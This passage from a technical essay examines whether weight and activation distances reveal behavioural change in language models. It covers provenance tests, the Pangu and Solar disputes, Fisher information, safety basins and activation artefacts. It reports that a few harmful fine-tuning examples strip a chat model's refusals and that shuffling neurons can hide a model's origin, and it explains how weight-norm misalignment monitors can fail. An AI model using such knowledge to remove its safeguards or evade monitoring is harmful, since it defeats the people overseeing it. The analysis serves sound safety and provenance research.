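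For the Pythia models, weight matching, the method that directly minimises weight distance, brought the weights closer together but left the merged model as bad as before or slightly worse. This matters for anyone who hopes to make weight distance a useful comparison by aligning the models first. The methods that worked used text and a loss function to tune the alignment to the models' behaviour on that text. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching left the order of neurons and heads almost unchanged and mainly made small corrections to the rotation, so even a small error in the rotation can apparently make the merged model much worse.

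Even learned matching sometimes fails. Li and Shen's barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, and they suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training may contribute. Their method also requires compatible architectures and vocabularies. Alignment can only remove differences that don't affect the function a model computes. If two models have learned different things, or have divided the same work among their neurons in different ways, some distance will remain under every reordering and rotation. A reader can't tell from the distance alone which of these is the cause.

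Alignment also lowers the distance between unrelated models, since it picks the best match from an enormous number of candidates. In the extreme case, a rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length. A tester therefore needs to know how close unrelated models get after the same alignment.

### What cosine distance leaves out

Symmetries can make identical models look far apart. Cosine distance can also hide real differences, because it ignores scale. Suppose one model gives two tokens logits of 1 and 0, and another gives them logits of 10 and 0. The cosine distance between these logit vectors is zero, but the first token's probability is 0.73 in one model and 0.99995 in the other. The second token appears in about a quarter of the first model's draws and about 1 in 22,000 of the second's.

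Multiplying a model's final matrix by 10 multiplies every logit by 10, which changes the predicted probabilities. A Frobenius distance would detect this change, but it can also be large when the model's function stays the same. For example, if we multiply by 10 all the matrices that write to the residual stream, including the embeddings, RMSNorm divides the factor out. The relative Frobenius distance for those matrices is 900%, yet the model computes the same function. Whether a change of scale matters therefore depends on where in the network it happens.

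### Cosine in billions of dimensions

The cosine between two independent random vectors with $n$ entries that average zero is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. Qwen-2.5-7B has roughly 7.6 billion weights, and for vectors of that length the cosine is about 0.00001. Two unrelated lists of weights would therefore be almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine distance very close to 1.

A fine-tuned model is at the other end of the scale. Suppose the update is perpendicular to the original weights and its norm is a fraction $r$ of theirs. Then

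$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad 1-\cos\theta \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

| Size of the update relative to the weights | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9999995 | 0.0000005 |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated weights | about 0 | about 1 |

Cosine distance easily separates related models from unrelated ones when their coordinates match. But it puts all the descendants of one base model in a tiny range near zero, where rounding can erase the differences between them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so software that rounds the cosine to this format would report exactly 1 for a 1% update.

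More digits solve the rounding problem, but all updates of the same size that are perpendicular to the base weights still give the same cosine distance from the base, whatever the model learned from them. Subtracting the base weights first and comparing the updates themselves helps. If two descendants have 1% updates that are perpendicular to each other, the cosine distance between their full weights is only 0.0001, but the distance between their updates is 1. Neither distance measures how much an update of a given size changes behaviour.

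### Testing whether models share an ancestor

Fine-tuning usually preserves coordinates, so a model's weights are good evidence of its descent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They call two models independent if their training started from independently drawn random weights, even if they were trained on the same data.

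The simplest version of the test randomly shuffles the neurons of one model, measures the Euclidean distance to the other model, and repeats this 99 times. Random initialisation and the usual training methods treat all neurons in a block alike, so each shuffled copy was as likely to come out of training as the original. If the models are independent, the original therefore has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest of the 100 versions. If it is the closest, the p-value is 0.01. Earlier researchers had found raw Euclidean distance unreliable because some related pairs were farther apart than some unrelated ones. This test instead compares the distance between two models with the distances measured after shuffling one of them.

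A faster version uses the cosine between weights to pair each neuron in one model with the most similar available neuron in the other, then checks whether the paired neurons appear in the same order in both models. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so with only 20 neurons the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Real blocks have thousands of neurons, so even a partial match is very strong evidence that the models are not independent. Zhu and colleagues combine the p-values from all the blocks.

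The researchers tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the tests identified all of them. For related pairs, the faster test gave p-values below the smallest number the software could represent, about 10⁻³⁰⁸. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama 2. The test also linked a larger model, Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B. To check for false alarms, they trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights. The p-values ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, so the tests did not mistake similar training for shared ancestry.

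Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test for gated blocks, where anyone who reorders the gate matrix has to reorder the up matrix in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results are not guaranteed to be exact p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were distributed much like true p-values. The test also still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained a block from scratch.

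The same test works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which of the larger model's layers the smaller one had inherited. Developers can also enlarge a model. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of Solar-10.7B, made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. One can still compare individual layers of such a pair.

### Fingerprints that survive shuffling

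Other methods avoid alignment by computing quantities that symmetries don't change. In the toy network, $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2$ equals 2 for the original, the swapped and the rescaled weights, and −2 for the network that returns $-x$. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses the matrix version of this sum, the product of the matrices that lead into and out of a block's hidden neurons. Unrelated models share part of this product, a multiple of the identity matrix, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it. In small GPT-2 models, this reduced the average cosine similarity of unrelated pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015. Random matrices of that size would have a cosine similarity of around 0.003, so the subtraction removed essentially all of the false similarity.

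Their score separated descendants from other models perfectly (AUROC 1.0), though the language models in that benchmark had only about 30 million weights. It also correctly classified 3 of 10 public models as relatives of LLaMA-2 and the other 7 as unrelated. Shuffling or rescaling neurons does not change the score, but rotating the residual stream would, because the product maps the stream back to itself. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the gate matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. Neither rotation nor reordering changes these values.

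Zhang and Goldstein start from the table of token vectors. They compute the rotation $U$ that best maps one model's table onto the other's, find the reordering $P$ closest to it, and measure how well the two agree with a number $t$, the trace of $PU^\top$. For vectors of length $d$, perfect agreement gives $t = d$. Their p-value is

$$p = d!\; e^{-t^2/2}$$

The factor $d!$ corrects for the search over all possible orders. With $d = 4{,}096$, even a modest $t$ of 300 gives a p-value of about $e^{-15{,}000}$. On LeaFBench, a benchmark for this task, the method reached an AUC of 1.000. Two earlier weight-based methods, PDF and HuRef, scored 0.995 and 0.994, and REEF, which compares activations, scored 0.896.

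These methods detect inherited weights, not similar behaviour. Thakur and Khoury count two models as unrelated if one was trained from scratch to imitate the other's outputs, even if it imitates them perfectly. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started from the same random weights. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury don't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

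Comparing outputs is a poor substitute for comparing weights when testing whether one model descends from another. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did. Shared training data can also make unrelated models look related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applied an existing output-similarity test to Pythia-1.4b. The score was 0.771 for a fine-tuned descendant and 0.798 for a model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same data. The test would have classified the separate model as a relative, with a p-value of about 0.00001. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that the Pythia models' outputs resembled those of RWKV-4-Pile, which is not a transformer, as much as they resembled one another's. All of these models were trained on the same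 text collection, the Pile.

### Two disputed cases

In the summer of 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), describes the PDF method. The method takes the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices at every layer, which gives four sequences per model. It rescales each sequence to mean 0 and variance 1, and compares the sequences between models. According to *LLM Fingerprint*, a repost of the project's page, the correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927.

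Huawei denied the accusation. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the team had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend platform and had followed the relevant standards when using open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that some commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations are not enough to show that two models are similar.

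The critics have a point, because the method reduces billions of weights to four numbers per layer, and two sequences that both rise with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the correlation between (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 5) is 0.98. PDF's high score on LeaFBench shows that the fingerprint carries information about ancestry, but interpreting 0.927 requires knowing how often unrelated models of similar design score that high. A test that matches individual neurons or token vectors would give much stronger evidence for or against shared ancestry.

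In another case, an analysis argued that Solar-Open-100B, from the Korean company Upstage, derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, because the cosine similarity between their normalisation weights was as high as 0.99. The accusers' repository now contains a correction. The normalisation weights, which are the learned scale factors of RMSNorm, are mostly positive, so they do not average zero and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule does not apply to them. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns but a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine gives −1.

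Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model, also had a raw cosine of 0.99 with each of them, which fell to 0.02 after correction. For INTELLECT-3, a known descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, the raw and corrected cosines were both close to 1. Sionic AI therefore withdrew the earlier conclusion. It did not declare the models independent, because the normalisation weights make up less than 0.0002% of Solar's total.

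## Whether a small change in weights means a small change in behaviour

A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's coordinates, so a distance between their weights compares corresponding weights. An alarm based on this distance also needs a small distance to mean a small change in behaviour. A transformer's output probabilities are a continuous function of its weights, so a small enough change in the weights keeps the change in the probabilities below any chosen limit. Whether this helps in practice depends on how small the weight change must be and whether real fine-tunes stay below that size.

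### A limit that grows with every layer

The simplest argument for the premise uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a number $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(\theta+\delta)-f(\theta)\rVert \le K\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights in one vector, $\delta$ is the change to them, and $f$ gives the logits for some prompt. If $K$ were 10, moving the weights a distance of 0.001 could not move any logit by more than 0.01.

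In a deep network, $K$ contains a product over the layers. For example, the toy network $f(x) = w_{32}\cdots w_2 w_1 x$ multiplies its input by one weight per layer. If all 32 weights are 2 and $x$ is 1, adding 0.001 to $w_1$ changes the output by $0.001 \times 2^{31}$, or about 2.1 million. When the layers are matrices, each contributes its spectral norm to the product, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

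Each transformer layer adds its output to a residual stream, but a small change in the stream can still grow large over many layers. Suppose a change in the stream alters what each layer adds by at most half as much. Each layer then multiplies the change by up to 1.5, and the last 31 layers of a 32-layer model multiply it by up to $1.5^{31}$, or about 290,000. A shift of 0.001 after the first layer could become a shift of 290 after the last. Since a gap of only 10 between two logits almost rules out the less likely token, a tester can learn almost nothing about behaviour from a limit this large.

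The limit is so loose because it covers the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the change as much as it can. Few changes are amplified that much, so a useful estimate has to account for a change's direction as well as its size.

### What a step costs in each direction

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $y$ after some prompt. If the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta+\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is the average of $\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+\delta}(y)$ over tokens sampled from the old model. For a small step,

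$$\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y) \approx \log p_\theta(y) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of $\log p_\theta(y)$ with respect to the weights.

The average of $g$ is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,g_y = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Differentiating once more shows that the average of $H$ is minus the average of $gg^\top$. Only the second-order term survives:

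$$D(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Averaging it over many prompts gives the average divergence on those prompts.

Suppose a model has two weights and its Fisher information matrix is $F = \text{diag}(100,\ 0.0001)$. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Changing the second weight by 0.1 gives 0.0000005 nats. Both changes have the same Euclidean length, but the first changes the predictions a million times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

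Such Fisher values can easily arise. If a weight multiplies an activation of 20 and the result decides between two equally likely tokens, its Fisher value is $20^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 100$. If another weight multiplies an activation of 1 and affects a choice about which the model is already 99.99% certain, its value is about 0.0001. A step of 0.1 along the first weight turns a 50:50 choice into 88:12. The exact divergence is 0.43 nats, because the step is rather large for the approximation. The same step along the second weight raises 99.99% to 99.991%.

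A factor of a million is not extreme. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) estimated the Fisher values of individual entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices by averaging squared gradients over training examples. In Qwen2.5-3B, the values spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

The formula also predicts that random changes will be mild. For a step of length $r$ in a random direction among $n$ weights, the average cost is

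$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}(F)}{n}$$

where $\text{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. If one direction among 7.6 billion had a Fisher value of 100 and the rest had none, a random step of 0.1 would cost 0.5 nats divided by 7.6 billion. Training doesn't choose its direction at random, though. It follows the gradient of a loss, which favours the directions that change the model's predictions on the training examples.

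One could try to repair weight distance by multiplying each squared change by that weight's Fisher value. This uses only the diagonal of $F$ and ignores how weights interact. With

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}100 & -100\\ -100 & 100\end{pmatrix}$$

raising both weights by 0.1 costs nothing, because the effects cancel, while raising one and lowering the other costs 2 nats. The diagonal alone predicts 1 nat in both cases. The full matrix for a model with 7.6 billion weights would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries. It is much easier to run both models on the prompts and measure the divergence directly.

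### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and gave the altered models 80 harmful requests. All four models kept refusing while the change was small, then abruptly lost their safety as it grew. The researchers called the region where the models stayed safe a safety basin.

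Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to take LLaMA2-7B-chat out of the basin, the area of the weights where the model is safe. It then complied with 90% of the 80 requests, up from almost none. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples instead, it still refused nearly all of them. Peng and colleagues explain the difference by plotting both runs on a map of the weights, where harmful training leaves the basin and mixed training stays inside. This explanation is partly circular, because they drew the map through the two fine-tuned models and a model that complies is outside the basin by definition. The map also does not show that the width of the basin under random noise predicts how far fine-tuning can safely go.

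They also proposed a score for that purpose, the average safety margin over random directions. LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 90% of the requests and Vicuna with 95%. The score ranked the two models correctly, but LLaMA2's higher score came with little protection against the fine-tuning.

Small random changes can also matter when the model is close to switching from one behaviour to another. Four jailbreak prompts, written to get past LLaMA2's refusals, worked on the original model but became much less effective after slight changes to its weights. The changes made the model safer in this case, but a tester who assumed that nearby weights give the same answers would still have been wrong.

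### Five directions at equal length

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to other abilities and other kinds of direction. It tested safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and general knowledge with MMLU. The main models were the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model.

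For the random directions, they added independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on $n$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion weights, noise of 0.003 per weight has a length of about 260. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7.0 billion weights.)

Qwen's safety score stayed perfect up to a noise length of about 87, and its scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to about 130. Its coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at 260, 45% at about 440 and zero at about 520. Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter version was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version. Mistral had a relatively narrow basin for safety, and Llama and Qwen had relatively narrow ones for coding.

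Peng and colleagues saw capability decline gradually, without a flat basin. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how capability was measured. When they scored Qwen by the probability it gave to correct answers, the decline was smooth in their experiment too. A basin appears only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. This fits the Fisher formula, under which the predictions start to change with the first step, even if no answer switches between right and wrong until much later.

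The text of the answers can also differ inside the basin, where scores are equal. When asked for a plan to hack a government database, noisy copies of Qwen refused in different words from the original, even though the researchers always took the most likely token.

The researchers used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, meaning the change of a given length that damaged the model most. For the fine-tuning directions, they drew a straight line from Qwen2.5-7B through each of three fine-tuned versions and tested models along it at the same distances from the original as in the noise tests. The benign version was Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official release whose training data resembled the original's. The ordinary version was trained for one pass through Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the adversarial version for ten steps on AdvBench.

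| Direction from Qwen2.5-7B | Effect on safety | Effect on mathematics, coding and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None at first, then a steep fall | None at first, then a steep fall |
| Worst case | Collapse at the smallest step tested | Collapse at the smallest step tested |
| Benign fine-tuning | Much like random noise | Much like random noise |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Narrower basin, earlier fall | Narrower basin, earlier fall |
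| Adversarial fine-tuning | Rapid collapse | Much like random noise |

Models at the same distance from the original could therefore be intact, broken in every respect, or unsafe but otherwise capable. The worst direction was just as destructive in Llama and Mistral, though the researchers tested the fine-tuning directions only on Qwen.

The rescaling makes the adversarial curve easy to misread. In the paper's table of distances, fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights by only 0.071, so a point on the curve at length 87 is about 1,200 times as far from the starting weights as the model that the training actually produced. Chen and colleagues do not report how safe that model was. Peng and colleagues show that a handful of harmful examples can destroy a model's safety, but they do not report how far the weights moved. Together, the two papers make it likely that a very small change in weights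 can remove a model's safeguards.

Chen and colleagues also tried to explain emergent misalignment in this way. They computed two gradient directions for Qwen2.5-7B from Betley and colleagues' datasets of insecure and secure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure direction, while general knowledge held up about equally well along both. This shows again that distance alone isn't enough to predict a change in behaviour, since the two directions gave different results at the same distance. The explanation of emergent misalignment is incomplete, because AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

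### How far the guarantee reaches

The basins also provide the best case for the premise, because Chen and colleagues use them to prove a limit that holds in every direction. The method is randomized smoothing. Before each answer, the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, and the model's score $s(\theta)$ is its average over this noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, then

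$$s(\theta_1) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(s(\theta_0)\big) - \frac{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The formula describes the worst arrangement of safe and unsafe models for a given starting score. In that arrangement, a flat boundary through the space of weights separates the safe models from the unsafe ones. If 90% of the noisy copies are safe, the original weights are $1.28\sigma$ from the boundary. If fine-tuning moves the weights straight towards the boundary, they reach it after $1.28\sigma$, and half of the noisy copies made at that point are unsafe.

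This argument involves no product over layers, unlike the Lipschitz argument for the raw network. In a simpler version of the result, the average score can fall by at most $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ per unit of distance. With $\sigma = 0.003$, this limit is about 133, however deep the network is.

Qwen2.5-7B kept a safety score of at least 0.9 with noise of 0.003 per weight, according to the paper's statistical test. (An appendix gives the noise as 0.03, which is implausible because the model could no longer write working code at 0.006.) This result gives a guaranteed safety score for a weight change of any length: 0.83 at 0.001, 0.61 at 0.003, 0.50 at 0.0038 and 0.02 at 0.01. Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region, but a score of 0.02 guarantees almost nothing. To guarantee a score of 0.5 at that distance, the noisy model would need a safety score of 0.9996 before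 the change.

Real fine-tunes are much longer, as the distances in the paper show.

| Models compared | Distance between weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model and its pre-trained base | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
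| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its DeepSeek-distilled descendant | 359 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Even the fine-tune that moves the weights least moves them 18 times as far as 0.0038, the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to 0.5. The chat model is nearly 7,000 times that distance from its base. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tunes fall outside the guaranteed region, and point out that leaving it does not mean a model has lost anything.

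The model tolerates noise of length 260 but has a guarantee only for changes of about 0.004. Both can be true because the noise is spread over 7.6 billion directions, so it typically moves the weights by just 0.003 along any one of them. A fine-tune can put its whole change into a single direction, and the noise experiment didn't test a move of 260 units, or even one unit, along that direction.

The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies of the model, and few operators would add noise before every answer. It applies only to the benchmark used to measure the starting score, so a high score on AdvBench requests doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid giving subtly wrong medical advice.

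The table contains a direct counterexample to the premise, with no rescaling involved. The chat model and its base are 26 apart, a tenth of the length of the noise that left safety at 0.9 or above. Yet Chen and colleagues excluded base models from their tests because they found them unable to hold a conversation. All the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant moved the weights less than noise that hardly affects the assistant's refusals. In the other direction, the DeepSeek-distilled model is 359 away from its parent, beyond the basin's length of 251, and is a working reasoning model. (The paper says that all common fine-tunes lie inside the basin, but this one does not.)

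Another of their experiments lets us compare noise with fine-tuning in one small model. The researchers pre-trained versions of GPT-2 with 127 million weights and tracked the loss on the kind of text used in pre-training. For the version trained with the usual method, the loss started at 3.05. Adding noise of length about 390 to the weights raised it to 7.41. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised it to 8.53 while moving the weights a distance of only about 3.9, a hundredth as far.

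Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should set an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model. In their own figures, however, fine-tuning does more damage than noise at equal distances. They also trained a version with noise added to the weights, which reduced the loss to 3.52 after noise and 6.69 after fine-tuning. This suggests that robustness to noise can help. But a version trained with a form of dropout had a lower loss than the usual version after noise (4.97) and a higher loss after fine-tuning on C4 (10.42).

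### Where the weights change and where the function changes

A tester might look at which weights changed instead of adding up all the changes. Sehanobish and Lovering trained only a small set of entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices, chosen either at random or by their Fisher values. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces the better ones. They report that the weights moved by similar amounts under both choices, but the effects were very different depending on which entries were trained.

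| Model | KL divergence from the original: random entries | KL divergence: high-Fisher entries | Accuracy on MATH-500: original | Random entries | High-Fisher entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.283 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.012 | 0.240 | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.008 | 0.154 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 76.0% |

The divergence was about 20 to 70 times as large when training adjusted the high-Fisher entries, as expected from the Fisher formula. The researchers estimated it on the text of 100 mathematics problems, using only the 25 most likely tokens, so the figures are approximate. The gap is also relevant to attempts to predict forgetting from the size of the weight change, or to monitor for misalignment with the norm of a LoRA update.

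Changes in randomly chosen weights can still matter, however. With supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca data, changing random entries did almost as well as changing selected ones, averaging 71.1% against 71.5% over seven benchmarks. Successive training steps pushed the weights in similar directions, so almost any subset could learn something. With GRPO, the steps were nearly perpendicular and mostly cancelled out. How much a given change in weights affects behaviour therefore depends partly on the training method, which a tester may not know.

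The important entries were also unevenly distributed. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention's value and output matrices contain 8% of the entries in $B$ but 75% of the 10,000 entries the researchers selected by Fisher value for the MATH problems. Most of the selected entries were in the early layers, yet the models' internal predictions differed most in the late layers. A small change early in the network can grow as it passes through later layers, so the layer whose weights change most need not be the one where the computation differs most.

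Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared changes in weights with changes in function, layer by layer. They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason. They measured the change in weights by the relative Frobenius distance in each layer. To measure the change in function, they calculated how similar the activations at each point in a model were to those at every other point, and summarised each layer's place in this pattern with a single coordinate. Gradient displacement is the shift in that coordinate between two models, and is unrelated to the gradients used in training.

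Over twelve comparisons, a layer's weight change was unrelated to its displacement, with a median rank correlation of −0.014. Displacement peaked clearly in a few neighbouring layers, while the weight changes were spread more widely.

Displacement measures only internal geometry, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether it picked out layers that mattered for behaviour. They copied a block of layers from each reasoning model into the matching instruction-tuned model, with no further training. Blocks chosen by displacement raised accuracy by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. In all 18 combinations of model and problem set, they did better than blocks of the same width placed where the weights had changed most, though the 18 results are not independent because they come from six models. A copied block also has to work with layers from another model,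 so the experiment tests which layers carry a transferable skill, and these may not be the layers whose function changed most.

In one of their experiments, two edits moved the weights by exactly the same distance but had different effects on accuracy. They swapped six layers between a medical model and the general model it came from, then gave both 1,273 medical exam questions. The general model's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, while the medical model's went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a difference that could be chance. The distances are equal because each edit is the reverse of the other.

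## What distances between activations measure

Two edits that move the weights equally far can change the activations by very different amounts, so activation distance might avoid some of the problems of weight distance. But it is harder to define, because it depends on which prompts, token positions and layers the tester chooses and how the tester combines them.

### Three answers from the same activations

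Suppose each activation vector has only two coordinates, and a tester runs two models on two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Tested model | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |

The cosine distance between the models is 0.02 on each prompt. If the tester averages over the prompts before comparing, both models have the vector (10, 0) and the distance is 0. If the tester instead centres the data by subtracting each model's average vector from its activations, prompt A changes from (10, 1) to (0, 1) in one model and from (10, −1) to (0, −1) in the other. The distance on that prompt is then 2, the maximum. A claim that the activations "hardly moved" can therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the tester averaged or centred them, which the report may leave out.

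The distance also depends on which layer is monitored, because a change to one layer can affect activations only in that layer and later ones. If fine-tuning changed only layers 13 and above, a monitor at layer 12 will measure a distance of exactly zero.

Some token positions carry almost no information about the prompt. Many models' inputs start with the same special token. Later tokens can't affect it, so its activations are the same for every prompt. Qwen3-4B has no such token, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that one token in the model's input still develops a huge activation vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of fine-tuning left different patterns in the activations at the last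 token of the prompt. Pooling the last 16 tokens made these differences much weaker.

### One large coordinate

In the example above, the shared coordinate of 10 kept the cosine distance small while the other coordinate reversed. The same thing happens in real models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ into one contribution per coordinate:

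$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

One study measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity between the activations of random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two of XLNet's layers, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

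We can use these figures to calculate how much a cosine distance could reveal. If the large coordinate is exactly 180 in both vectors, it contributes 32,400 to each vector's squared length, and the other 767 coordinates together contribute about 460.

| Change to the other 767 coordinates | Cosine distance with the large coordinate | Cosine distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated values of the same size | 0.014 | 0.99 |
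| Every sign reversed | 0.028 | 2 |

In general, if two vectors share a coordinate $C$ and the rest of each vector has length $r$, their cosine is at least $(C^2-r^2)/(C^2+r^2)$. When $C$ is large, the distance is approximately

$$1-\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2C^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the remaining parts of the two vectors. The constant $C$ then simply divides every distance by the same amount. Percentages of a maximum, such as the 28% and 45% in the Llama experiment with bad medical advice, would survive this. A fixed alarm threshold would not carry over to a layer or model with a different $C$.

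If the large coordinate varies between tokens, it dominates the distance instead of reducing it. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed from the remaining coordinates explained 3% of the variation in the original cosines. For GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The coordinates that affected the cosine most were not the ones that affected the predictions most, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT.

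According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a few activation coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, usually at a single token position. These coordinates change little from one input to another, though removing them can make a model worse. Their size differs widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the last layers of Llama-3-8B. The difference may be partly due to the choice of tokens.

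*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) shows how very large coordinates can make cosine similarity misleading. The researchers looked for the direction that represents negation in each of four languages. In two Gemma 3 models, the average cosine similarity between the languages' directions was 0.960 and 0.965. Very large coordinates had substantially inflated these values, making them weaker evidence for a shared concept of negation than they appear. The researchers therefore set those coordinates to zero before comparing directions.

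Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the cosine between two words' vectors match human judgements of similarity more closely. A tester comparing two models also has to decide whose mean to subtract. Subtracting each model's own mean removes any shift that fine-tuning adds equally to every prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* relied on that average shift. Subtracting the reference model's mean from both models preserves the shift.

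### What each measure ignores

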